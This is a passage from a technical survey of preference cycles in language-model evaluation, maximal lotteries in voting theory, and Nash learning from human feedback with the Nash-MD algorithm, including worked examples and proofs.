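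This doesn't show that newer judges are less consistent, because the two studies use different data and methods. Definitions also vary. *TrustJudge* (2025) combines full cycles and violations that involve ties in one measure. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) counts only full cycles, and reports both the share of trios that form one and the share of documents with at least one. The second figure can be far higher, because eight answers to one document make 56 trios, and a single cycle among them is enough to count the document.

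Research on models' own preferences, rather than their judgments of answers, suggests that cycles become rarer as models improve. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) covers 20 models and finds a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle in choices involving Quora questions. Position bias accounts for some of this correlation. Without the six most biased models, it weakens to −0.60, and the rank correlation of −0.43 is no longer statistically significant.

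The newest model covered here with a published test of this kind is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), models chose between pairs of moral violations. For the most severe violations, the choices of GPT-5.2 and Gemini fitted a single ranking of seven moral principles in at least one order of presentation, while Llama 4's choices were intransitive in both orders. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that a model's repeated choices can come from several competing orderings. Pooling those choices can produce a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox, even if each ordering is transitive.

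Fewer studies have measured cycles in human judgments. Visitors to Arena each compare two answers to their own prompt, so their votes can reveal cycles between models but not between three answers to the same prompt. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found a cycle between models in 33,000 Arena conversations released in July 2023. In these conversations, gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by two votes, RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B by 20, and ChatGLM-6B beat gpt4all-13b-snoozy by two. One voter switching sides would have turned either two-vote win into a tie. All three models were in the lower half of the table, while GPT-4 beat all 19 of its rivals.

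More recent Arena votes also have a clear winner. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes the maximal lottery for these votes, a mixture of models that no rival beats on average. The lottery gives all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, so no other model beats it head to head.

### Ranking agents by voting

Lanctot and colleagues treat the evaluation of AI agents as an election. Each task counts as one voter that ranks the agents by their scores on that task, and a voting rule combines the rankings. An evaluator then doesn't have to decide how many points on one task are worth a point on another, but loses information about how large each win was.

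They compare nine voting rules and favour maximal lotteries. A lottery gives a mixture rather than a ranking, so they build a ranking by applying it repeatedly. The agents with positive probability form the top level, and a new lottery over the remaining agents gives the next level. In the five-voter table, B comes first, R second and G last. In the three-response cycle, all three responses share one level. A level with several agents indicates a cycle or a tie, which an ordinary list of scores would hide.

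Lanctot and colleagues ranked 25 language models this way on AgentBench, a set of eight tasks. The top six levels each held a single model, with GPT-4 first. Models shared levels only further down, where ties are common because the eight tasks are the only voters.

Nash averaging, an earlier method, also uses an equilibrium, but of a game in which one player picks agents and the other picks the tasks on which those agents do worst. On AgentBench, it put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, 13.5% on household tasks and none on the other six tasks, which left GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-Turbo. In a maximal lottery, both players pick agents, so every task still counts as a vote.

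Lanctot and colleagues also tested how well voting rules predict new results, using 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. They compared the rules with Elo, the chess rating system, which uses much the same formula as Bradley-Terry. Copeland's rule predicted the finishing order in held-out games better than Elo, while the Borda count did worse. They did not test maximal lotteries, so the results support using head-to-head comparisons but not combining them with maximal lotteries in particular.

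Pooling voters can hide large differences between groups. Khalaf and colleagues grouped Arena votes by the language of the prompt and compared the groups' preferences. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two groups drawn at random disagreed 42% to 47% of the time. A small change in the mix of voters can then greatly change the lottery. In one of their examples, English speakers prefer model 1 to both rivals, while Spanish speakers have a cycle in which model 3 beats model 1. If English speakers are 51% of the voters, model 1 gets all the probability. If they are 49%, models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each and model 2 gets 1%.

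Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which make the worst result in any group as good as possible. With Arena voters grouped by language, the robust lottery divides its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. It raises the win rate in the groups that the ordinary lottery serves worst and modestly lowers it in the groups that the ordinary lottery serves best.

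*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a prompt or a group of users. This is difficult mainly because a log of votes usually covers only a few pairs of models in any one context. The paper's method, NashEval, predicts the margin for every pair and corrects the predictions using the errors on recorded comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that seldom appear. It then trains a model to output the equilibrium mixture for a new context directly.

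Ma and colleagues tested NashEval on ten language models and 8,742 prompts. They sampled the preferences from three judges, each with a consistent ranking, so any cycles came from combining the judges. For each method, they measured the average margin the strongest opponent could achieve against its chosen mixture. This was 0.423 for one maximal lottery covering all prompts, 0.395 for a Bradley-Terry model that accounted for the prompt and used a similar correction, and 0.380 for NashEval. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering the prompt, and less from allowing for cycles. Even against NashEval, an opponent who knew the true preferences could win 69% of the time. A simpler Bradley-Terry model, without the correction, also beat NashEval head to head by a margin of 0.014. In a separate simulation, NashEval outperformed the Bradley-Terry methods with three or more voters, but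 had no clear advantage over the corrected one with a single voter, when cycles were impossible.

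## The maximal lottery in voting theory

The maximal lottery, which Lanctot et al. and Khalaf et al. use to compare language models, comes from voting theory, where a lottery is a probability distribution over the options. When a cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, the rule assigns probabilities to the options instead of selecting a single winner. A lottery may give all its probability to one option, so the rule doesn't have to randomise.

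### Definition and history

Let M(x, y) be the margin of option x over option y. If one draws x from a lottery p and y from a lottery q, the expected margin is

M(p, q) = Σ_x Σ_y p(x) q(y) M(x, y).

A lottery p is maximal if M(p, q) is at least zero for every lottery q. Checking p against each single option is enough, since its margin over a mixture is an average of its margins over the options in the mixture. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) restates the condition in terms of voters: there is no lottery q for which a randomly drawn voter is more likely to prefer q's result to p's than p's to q's.

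Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn later developed the idea independently. *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (Fishburn, 1984) describes a procedure that builds the lottery from ballots and draws the winner from it. The procedure always selects a majority winner when one exists, and it never selects an option when every voter prefers the same alternative to it. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) recounts how economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered the rule or close variants of it.

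The variants differ in how they use the margins. Kreweras considered only who won each contest, so a narrow win counted as much as a landslide. Fishburn allowed any transformation of the margins that treats wins and losses symmetrically. The definition above, now the usual one, uses the margins unchanged.

### Why a maximal lottery always exists

Imagine a game in which two players each choose a lottery, and the second pays the first M(p, q). John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that in any finite game of this kind

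max_p min_q M(p, q) = min_q max_p M(p, q).

The left side is the largest expected margin the first player can guarantee against an opponent who knows p, and the right side is the smallest margin the second player can hold the first player to. Both sides equal the same value v. Swapping the players only reverses the sign of the margin, because M(p, q) = −M(q, p), so the right side also equals −v and v must be zero. A lottery that achieves the maximum on the left therefore has an expected margin of at least zero against every q, so it is maximal.

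The theorem requires that players be allowed to use mixed strategies. In the three-response cycle, the best margin that a single response can guarantee is −0.2, achieved by always giving B.

The same reasoning gives a way to compute the answer, as a linear program:

maximise v, subject to Σ_x p(x) M(x, y) ≥ v for every option y, Σ_x p(x) = 1 and p(x) ≥ 0.

Standard software solves this in time polynomial in the number of options. Since the best v is zero, one can also set v to zero and look for any p that meets the constraints. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) presents the problem this way. There is nearly always just one solution, and always just one if an odd number of voters each submit a strict ranking. When there are several solutions, as in an exact tie between two options, any mixture of them is also maximal.

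### The two shared tables

In the five-voter table, always choosing B gives a margin of 0.2 over R, 0.2 over G and zero over B itself, so it is a maximal lottery. It is the only one, because a lottery that chooses B with probability p(B) has a margin of −0.2 × (1 − p(B)) against B, which is negative unless p(B) is 1. The same argument shows that any Condorcet winner receives all the probability.

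The three-response cycle needs a mixture. The lottery's expected margins over A, B and C must satisfy

- 0.4 p(C) − 0.2 p(B) ≥ 0,
- 0.2 p(A) − 0.6 p(C) ≥ 0,
- 0.6 p(B) − 0.4 p(A) ≥ 0.

The second condition gives p(A) ≥ 3p(C), the first gives 3p(C) ≥ 1.5p(B), and the third gives 1.5p(B) ≥ p(A). This chain starts and ends with p(A), so every inequality must be an equality. The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, or 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C. All three responses had a win rate of 0.5 against this same mixture when it was the fixed opponent, so every expected margin is zero.

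A has the largest share of the probability, although its win rate against a uniform opponent, 0.467, is tied with C's for the lowest. B has the highest win rate, 0.567, but only a third of the probability. The lottery needs A to offset B's large margin over C, because A is the only response that beats B.

The calculation works for any three-way cycle. Let a be A's margin over B, b be B's over C, and c be C's over A. Zero margins against A and B require c p(C) = a p(B) and a p(A) = b p(C), so

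p(A) : p(B) : p(C) = b : c : a.

In a three-way cycle, each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example in which a hundred delegates consider four budget proposals. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10, so C gets 2/3 and A and B get 1/6 each. The fourth proposal, D, gets nothing, since it beats B by 10 votes but loses to both A and C by 80.

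### When a bigger win brings a smaller share

By this rule, A's share shrinks as its margin over B grows. The table below varies P(A ≻ B) in the three-response cycle and holds the other two contests fixed.

| P(A ≻ B) | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

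Raising A's margin over B from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers A's probability in the maximal lottery from 0.50 to 0.43. C's probability rises, although no voter has changed their mind about C. A's probability is highest when A beats B by the smallest possible margin, but if fewer than half of voters prefer A to B, B becomes the Condorcet winner and A's probability falls to zero.

This looks like a defect because voting theorists generally want extra support never to hurt an option, and here a judge who wants A to win could help A by hiding a preference for A over B. In the slides *Practical Preferential Voting Rules*, Brandt checks several voting rules against eleven known paradoxes. The maximal lottery avoids ten without qualification, and its entry for the other, "additional support", is in brackets. The Borda count suffers from three of the eleven and instant-runoff voting from seven.

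However, the ratio of A's share to B's stays at 3 to 2. A's share falls because, against an opponent who always gives B, the lottery's wins with A must make up for its losses with C, and less of A is enough when A beats B more heavily. That leaves room for more of C, which protects against an opponent who gives A. A does gain from doing better against C, the option that beats it. If C's win rate against A falls from 0.7 to 0.6, A's share rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

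An option's share is therefore the probability it must have for no rival to beat the lottery on average, which is different from how good the option is. This is not a fault for someone who wants such a lottery, but it is a real drawback for anyone who reads the shares as scores or expects voters to be strategic.

### The axioms behind the rule

Much of the case for maximal lotteries rests on two theorems. The first, by Brandl and colleagues, uses two axioms:

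- Population-consistency: if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together.
- Composition-consistency: adding variants of an option, which every voter ranks next to each other, does not change the probability of any other option. The variants divide the original's probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options.

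A rule satisfies both axioms exactly when it returns the maximal lotteries. The theorem also assumes some background conditions, mainly that the rule responds continuously to the votes, gives several answers only in negligibly rare cases, and selects the preferred option when a single voter chooses between two.

Maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency because the margins in a merged group are a weighted average of the margins in the two original groups, so a lottery that doesn't lose to any option in either group doesn't lose to any in the merged group. To see why they also satisfy composition-consistency, suppose that B in the three-response cycle comes in three wordings. Each wording does as well as B did against A and C, and the wordings form a cycle in which each beats the next by the same margin. Each wording then gets a third of B's 1/3 share, or 1/9. The lottery's margins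 over A and C stay the same, and the three wordings together break even against any one of them.

It is harder to prove that a rule satisfying both axioms must choose only maximal lotteries. Brandl and colleagues suppose that such a rule sometimes chooses a lottery that isn't maximal. They show that it would then have to give two conflicting answers throughout a region of possible electorates, which the background conditions forbid.

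No non-probabilistic rule can satisfy both axioms. The conflict goes back to the eighteenth-century dispute between Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. Borda's count satisfies population-consistency but can fail to choose a Condorcet winner, as it does in the five-voter table. In 1978 Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that no non-probabilistic rule can both satisfy population-consistency and always choose the Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery does both, and it is the only one of the nine rules in Lanctot and colleagues' comparison that combines these two properties with protection against clones.

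Population-consistency also explains why the rule should use the margins without transforming them. Cubing the margins first preserves composition-consistency but violates population-consistency when there are four or more options. The choice makes a large difference in the three-response cycle, where cubed margins give A 75%, B 22% and C 3%, while Kreweras's version gives each response a third.

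The second theorem starts from Kenneth Arrow's famous impossibility result of 1951. Arrow considered methods that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and proved that only a dictatorship meets two apparently modest conditions. Brandl and Brandt apply these conditions to lotteries and add a third:

- Pareto optimality: if no voter prefers q to p and at least one prefers p to q, the group prefers p to q.
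- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group compares lotteries over some set of options depends only on how the voters compare those lotteries.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which voter casts which ballot.

They avoid Arrow's conclusion by no longer requiring the group's preferences to form a ranking. They instead require that small changes to a lottery never reverse a strict preference, and that if the group prefers both p and q to r, it also prefers any mixture of p and q to r. They also impose a technical symmetry condition. With five or more options, only one method remains. Under this method, the group prefers p to q when M(p, q) is positive, and the maximal lotteries are those that no other lottery beats. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite this result in support of using maximal lotteries to train language models.

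The theorem holds only if each voter prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give the better option, so the strength of their preferences can't count. A voter who ranks a first, b second and c last must prefer a 51% chance of a and a 49% chance of c to getting b for certain, even if c is a disaster.

The group's preferences can still be cyclic. A standard objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump, in which someone pays a little for each of an endless series of swaps. Brandl and Brandt reply that a group free to choose any mixture could take the maximal lottery at the start and would never prefer to swap it. This answers the objection only if mixtures are available.

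### The von Neumann winner

Computer scientists came to the same rule through the dueling bandits problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions and sees which one wins a noisy comparison. For example, a search engine can blend the results of two ranking methods on one page and record which results the user clicks. Most earlier work assumed that one action beats all the others. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) dropped this assumption and proposed the von Neumann winner, which is another name for the maximal lottery. It is a distribution over actions that wins at least half the time against every action. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) later used it as the goal for reinforcement learning from general preferences.

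Dudík and colleagues tested the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists, using simulated clicks and sets of methods drawn from a collection of 136. The chance that a set contained a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the sets grew. Even so, in over a million preference tables, the von Neumann winner never gave positive probability to more than five methods, and in the vast majority it used only one or three.

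The option with the highest average win rate can be missing from the mixture. In a table of five actions that Dudík and colleagues constructed, the fourth action has the highest Borda score, 0.54, and wins the most head-to-head contests, but it loses to the first action 75% of the time. The von Neumann winner mixes the first three actions equally and leaves out the fourth, which wins only 48% of the time against that mixture. Such disagreements were rare in the search data. In over 99.9% of those tables, the mixture included at least one of the actions with the most head-to-head wins.

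### Copies and near-copies

Duplicates matter here because a large collection of policies may contain many that behave identically. If someone adds an exact copy of an option, the copy and the original split the original's share, and no other share changes. The Borda rule lacks this property, so rewording the answers could change its winner in the five-voter table.

Near-copies are harder to deal with because, as Halpern and colleagues warn, they can change the maximal lottery no matter how close they are to the original. Suppose we add B′, a rewording of B, to the five-voter table. B′ does as well as B against R and G, but 50.1% of judges prefer it to B. B′ is now the Condorcet winner, and B's probability falls from 1 to 0. This does little harm if B and B′ have the same content, since that content still gets all the probability.

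Near-copies are more troubling when the original options are almost tied. Suppose 50.1% of judges prefer X to Y, so X gets everything. If we add a near-copy, X′, and 50.1% prefer Y to X′ and 50.1% prefer X′ to X, the three options form an even cycle and each gets a third. Y's share rises from 0 to 1/3, although the win rates of X and X′ against Y differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Shrinking all the margins equally gives the same result. The rule is steadier away from ties. If the original lottery is unique, a close enough copy changes the shares of the other options only slightly.

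A genuinely new option can have the same effect when the margins are large. In the three-response cycle, A gets all the probability when only A and B are available, but adding C raises B's probability from 0 to 1/3. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) uses a similar example to prove that the rule isn't "regular", which would require that adding an option never raise the probability of an existing one.

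This is consistent with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because that axiom concerns only comparisons, and the group prefers A to B both before and after C arrives. Always choosing A is no longer safe, though, because C beats it. Removing an option that has zero probability, however, leaves the lottery maximal, so the delegates' budget would be the same if proposal D had never existed.

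### Leaving the choice to chance

Critics often complain that maximal lotteries can leave a decision to chance. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery for the American presidency would be highly controversial, but point out that every fair rule needs some way to break ties and that the maximal lottery randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner. Random dictatorship, which draws one voter and adopts that voter's first choice, randomises in almost every election.

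How often the maximal lottery would randomise depends on how common cycles are. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that Condorcet's paradox is probably not widespread. They also cite simulations with 15 voters, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% with fifty. The defence that randomisation would be rare is therefore weaker when there are many options.

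A random choice is easier to accept when a group makes the same small decision repeatedly, such as where to have lunch, because luck evens out. If the group can divide what it is choosing, it can avoid chance altogether. Brandl and Brandt's delegates, for example, can blend the three budgets in the proportions 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 instead of drawing one at random.

These replies don't help someone who has to accept the result of a single draw, because the lottery's guarantee applies only before the draw. In the three-response cycle, the lottery draws C one time in six, and 80% of judges would then have preferred B. On average, judges prefer the drawn response's strongest rival 68% of the time. Always giving B would reduce this to 60%. The lottery is better than always giving B against an opponent who has to commit before seeing the draw, because such an opponent can beat B 60% of the time but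 can beat the lottery at most half the time.

### Small majorities that take everything

When there are only two options, the maximal lottery is majority rule, so an option with 51% of the votes is chosen with probability 1. An alternative is the proportional lottery, which gives each option a probability equal to its share of the vote. Brandt notes that this avoids the "tyranny of the majority", since a minority always has some chance of getting its way.

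The main defence of majority rule here is that it satisfies more people on average. Fishburn and Gehrlein (1977), in *Towards a Theory of Elections with Probabilistic Preferences*, compared a range of lottery rules for two candidates, from a coin toss to simple majority, and found that majority rule gave higher expected satisfaction than the proportional lottery. If a fraction s of the voters are in the majority, majority rule satisfies that fraction, and the proportional lottery satisfies s² + (1 − s)² on average. With a two-thirds majority, the figures are 67% and 56%. With a 51% majority, they are 51% and 50.02%, so the benefit nearly vanishes in close contests, where the objection is strongest.

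Brandt adds that the proportional lottery sometimes imposes an option that most voters oppose. The lottery also conflicts with the axioms, since random dictatorship, which is the proportional lottery when there are two options, satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. Suppose one voter ranks a first, b′ second and b third, and another ranks b first, b′ second and a third. Random dictatorship gives b a probability of 1/2 and b′ a probability of 0, although the voters are evenly split between b and b′.

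Other proportional rules exist. *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament* (Sprumont, 2025) studies rules that choose between any two options in proportion to their votes. More than one of these rules treats all options alike and makes choices that could have come from drawing a ranking at random.

Abrupt changes also occur with more than two options, as in Khalaf and colleagues' example of English and Spanish speakers. In the three-response cycle, A's share collapses when P(A ≻ B) falls below one half. An estimate of this probability from 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so even that many comparisons may not show whether the probability is above or below one half.

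## Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), in which the players in the game behind the maximal lottery are language models. A developer first trains a preference model, then looks for the policy whose lowest win rate against any rival is as high as possible.

Earlier work had already studied the Nash equilibrium policy under the name "von Neumann winner". Munos and colleagues added a KL penalty, developed an algorithm suited to large models, and tested it on a real language task.

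### A model that compares two responses

A preference model takes the prompt and two responses, and returns an estimate of P(y ≻ y'). Training minimises −log P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) over the recorded comparisons. Reward-model training minimises the same loss, but a preference model doesn't have to compute the probability from a difference between two scores, so its estimates can form a cycle.

Munos and colleagues built their preference model from a pretrained language model. They prompted it to act as an expert rater of summaries, converted one of its outputs into a number between 0 and 1, and trained it on 92,820 human comparisons. A version with 3 billion parameters agreed with the human choice in about 78% of test comparisons, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. Increasing the size from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters helped little.

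Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, found a larger gap on reasoning tasks. They trained a preference model and a reward model from Llama 3 8B on the same comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer. On reasoning, the preference model was right 94.8% of the time and the reward model 87.8%. On chat and safety, the two were within two percentage points. Most reasoning questions have a correct answer, so the preference model's advantage there probably comes from comparing two answers side by side rather than from capturing cycles.

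Comparing pairs also has drawbacks. A reward model can score eight responses in eight passes, while a preference model needs 28 to compare every pair. A preference model also reads the two responses in a particular order, and an ordinary network doesn't guarantee that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to 1, as the theory requires. Averaging over both orders, as Xu and colleagues did with their judges, fixes this but doubles the number of passes.

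### The preference game

Suppose one player chooses a policy π and another chooses π'. The first player's payoff is the win rate P(π ≻ π'), and the second player's is P(π' ≻ π), so the payoffs always add up to 1. NLHF looks for

π* = arg max_π min_π' P(π ≻ π').

No policy can guarantee a win rate above 1/2, because it wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself. The minimax theorem shows that some policy π* wins at least half the time against every policy, by the same argument that proves a maximal lottery exists. Both players using π* is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching to another policy, which would win at most half the time against π*.

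The win rate is an average over prompts, but if the policy can take any form, the guarantee holds for each prompt separately. A rival that copied π* on every prompt except one would tie on the copied prompts, so if it won more than half the time on the remaining prompt, it would also win more than half the time overall, contradicting the guarantee.

Real training only gets close to the equilibrium. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, describe the usual measure of the remaining distance, the duality gap:

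gap(π) = max_π' P(π' ≻ π) − min_π' P(π ≻ π').

Since the two payoffs add up to 1, this gap equals twice the strongest opponent's win rate, minus 1. In the three-response cycle, the gap is 0.4 for a policy that always gives A, because C beats A 70% of the time. It is 0.2 for a policy that always gives B, 0.13 for one that gives all three equally often, and zero for the equilibrium, which gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

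Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that an average win rate hides rare disasters. Suppose that one time in ten a policy gives a harmful answer that every judge rejects, and that it wins 5/9 of its other comparisons with a given opponent. Its overall win rate is 0.9 × 5/9 = 1/2, so the preference game treats it as no worse against that opponent than a harmless policy that wins half the time. Horwitz and colleagues propose giving bad outcomes extra weight in the payoff. Their objection also applies to maximising the win rate against a fixed opponent, since that win rate is an average too.

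### A population with three types of people

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better than the policy with the highest reward. Their example has three responses and three types of people:

- Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁.
- Type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃.
- Type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂.

Each type is indifferent about the other two pairs and chooses at random within each. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and types 2 and 3 make up 1/3 + ε/2 each, where ε is small and can be positive or negative.

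For each pair, only one type has a firm preference, so the margin equals that type's share of the population. For example, y₂ beats y₁ by 1/3 − ε. The three responses form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. These probabilities are 1/3 + ε/2 for y₁, 1/3 + ε/2 for y₂ and 1/3 − ε for y₃.

A reward model ranks the responses by Borda score. If all three are equally common in the data, the scores are 1/2 + ε/4 for y₁, 1/2 − ε/4 for y₂ and 1/2 for y₃. y₁ therefore ranks first when ε is positive, and y₂ when it is negative.

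| Type 1's share | Policy with the highest reward | Equilibrium probabilities of y₁, y₂, y₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 32.3% | always y₁ | 33.8%, 33.8%, 32.3% |
| 33.3% | any (all three tie) | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| 34.3% | always y₂ | 32.8%, 32.8%, 34.3% |

When the population shifts by two percentage points, the reward-maximising policy switches from one response to another, but no equilibrium probability changes by more than two points.

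The contrast is smaller in practice, because RLHF normally includes a KL penalty. When ε is near zero, the fitted scores are approximately ε, −ε and 0. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.05, the RLHF policy at ε = 0.01 gives y₁ 40% of the time, y₂ 27% and y₃ 33%. At ε = −0.01, the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ swap. The policy still shifts more than the equilibrium does, but it now changes continuously with ε.

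The equilibrium moves gradually here because the change in population doesn't break the cycle. When a change does break a cycle, the equilibrium can jump too, as it does in the three-response cycle when P(A ≻ B) falls below one half.

The equilibrium probabilities also do not represent the types in proportion to their numbers. Suppose type 1 shrinks to 20% of the population and the other two grow to 40% each. The equilibrium then gives y₁ and y₂ 40% each and y₃ 20%. The probability of y₃, type 3's favourite, falls even though type 3 has grown, while that of y₂, type 1's favourite, rises. The example supports only the narrower claim that the equilibrium keeps several responses in use when the population is split in a cycle.

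### Adding a KL penalty

A preference model is reliable mainly for responses like those in its training data. Ye and colleagues give this as a main reason for keeping the policy close to the reference. Munos and colleagues therefore change the first player's payoff to

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Each player loses some payoff for moving away from the reference, and the other player gains the same amount. This gain doesn't affect the recipient's own choice, but it keeps the sum of the payoffs at 1, so the argument for a guarantee of one half still works.

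At equilibrium, each policy must be the best reply to the other. The best reply to a fixed opponent is the IPO formula, so if both players use π,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

The policy appears on both sides because it is its own opponent. Game theorists call this a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better options without always choosing the best one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that IPO has the same solution if its comparisons come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset.

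The unpenalised game can have several equilibria when there are exact ties, but the penalised game has only one. Suppose that π and ρ both satisfy the equilibrium condition. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

log π(y) − log ρ(y) = [P(y ≻ π) − P(y ≻ ρ)]/τ + constant.

Now multiply both sides by π(y) − ρ(y) and add up over all responses. The constant disappears because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The left side becomes KL(π ‖ ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ π), and the right side becomes

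[P(π ≻ π) − P(π ≻ ρ) − P(ρ ≻ π) + P(ρ ≻ ρ)]/τ = (1/2 − 1 + 1/2)/τ = 0.

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are identical, so π = ρ. Munos and colleagues use the same cancellation in a more general proof that doesn't assume the two players use the same policy.

Ye and colleagues explain why both players use the same policy at equilibrium. The game is symmetric, so if it is an equilibrium for the first player to use π and the second to use π', the reverse is also an equilibrium. There is only one equilibrium, so π and π' must be equal. A developer therefore needs to train only one language model, which can serve as both players.

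In the shared five-voter table, with a uniform reference and penalty τ = 0.1, IPO against a uniform opponent produces R 65% of the time and B 33%, while the equilibrium policy produces B 64% of the time and R 31%. In the shared three-response cycle, also with a uniform reference, the equilibrium changes with τ as follows.

| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 44% | 20% |
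| 0.01 | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| No penalty | 50% | 33% | 17% |

With a heavy penalty, the opponent is close to uniform, and B does best against it because B has the highest average win rate. As the penalty weakens, the opponent plays B more often, and A does better because it beats B.

The penalty also weakens the guarantee. The equilibrium policy still gets a payoff of at least 1/2 after penalties, but its plain win rate can fall below 1/2 against a rival that is further from the reference. At τ = 0.1, for instance, a rival that always gives B wins 52% of the time.

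### Nash-MD step by step

To find this equilibrium, Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that here adjust a policy by multiplying its probabilities. The algorithm starts from any policy that can give every response the reference policy can, then repeats three steps. Let π_t be the current policy and s_t the step size.

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy. The mixture is geometric, which means that it averages log-probabilities: π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − s_tτ) π_ref(y)^(s_tτ).
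2. Find each response's win rate against the mixture, P(y ≻ π̃_t).
3. Raise the probability of responses that do well: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) exp(s_t P(y ≻ π̃_t)).

The recommended step size is s_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), starting from t = 0. The reference's weight in the mixture, s_tτ, is 1 in the first round, 2/3 in the second and 1/2 in the third. The policy therefore plays first against the reference and later mostly against itself.

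In the three-response cycle with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the first round assigns probabilities of 21%, 58% and 21% to A, B and C. This is the IPO policy against a uniform opponent. After five rounds the probabilities are 32%, 51% and 16%, and with more rounds they converge to the equilibrium of 37%, 44% and 20%.

Munos and colleagues prove that every round satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − s_tτ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2s_t²,

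where π* is now the equilibrium of the penalised game. The first term shrinks the distance to the equilibrium, and the second is the error from taking a step of finite size. Mixing in the reference and raising the better responses also add a term, s_t[1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ π̃_t)]. This can't be positive, because π* gets at least 1/2 against every opponent, including the mixture, so the proof can drop it.

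The policy plays against the mixture π̃_t and not against itself because mixing produces a penalty term for π̃_t, which combines with the win rate into a single payoff only if π̃_t is also the opponent.

With the recommended step size, the distance after T rounds is at most

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

The proof is by induction. If the bound holds after t rounds, the next round leaves a distance of at most

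[t/(t + 2)] × 8/(τ²(t + 1)) + 8/(τ²(t + 2)²),

which is less than 8/(τ²(t + 2)).

The bound doesn't depend on how many responses are possible or how unlikely they are under the reference policy. This is useful for language models, which can produce an enormous number of responses, most of them very unlikely. However, halving τ, which weakens the penalty, quadruples the number of rounds needed for the same guarantee. The bound can also be very loose. After five rounds in the example above, it is 133, while the true distance is about 0.01.

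### Why the last policy matters

Many older methods for solving such games, including fictitious play, guarantee only that the average of the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium. In each round, fictitious play finds the best reply to an even mixture of all the opponent's earlier policies. In the three-response cycle, the latest policy can keep jumping between A, B and C while the average approaches 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

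That average is just three numbers when there are three possible responses. For a large language model, the average after 10,000 rounds is a mixture of 10,000 networks, so a developer would have to keep them all and draw one at random for each response. Fictitious play also needs responses from the earlier networks during training. Nash-MD needs only the current model and the reference, and the developer can deploy the last model it produces.

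Averaging the networks' parameters would save memory, but the resulting network doesn't generally behave like a mixture of the originals. Munos and colleagues tried a version of this called Nash-EMA, in which the opponent is a network whose parameters are a running average of past ones. In their experiment, the Nash-EMA models won 27% to 45% of comparisons with the best Nash-MD model.

### The summarisation experiment

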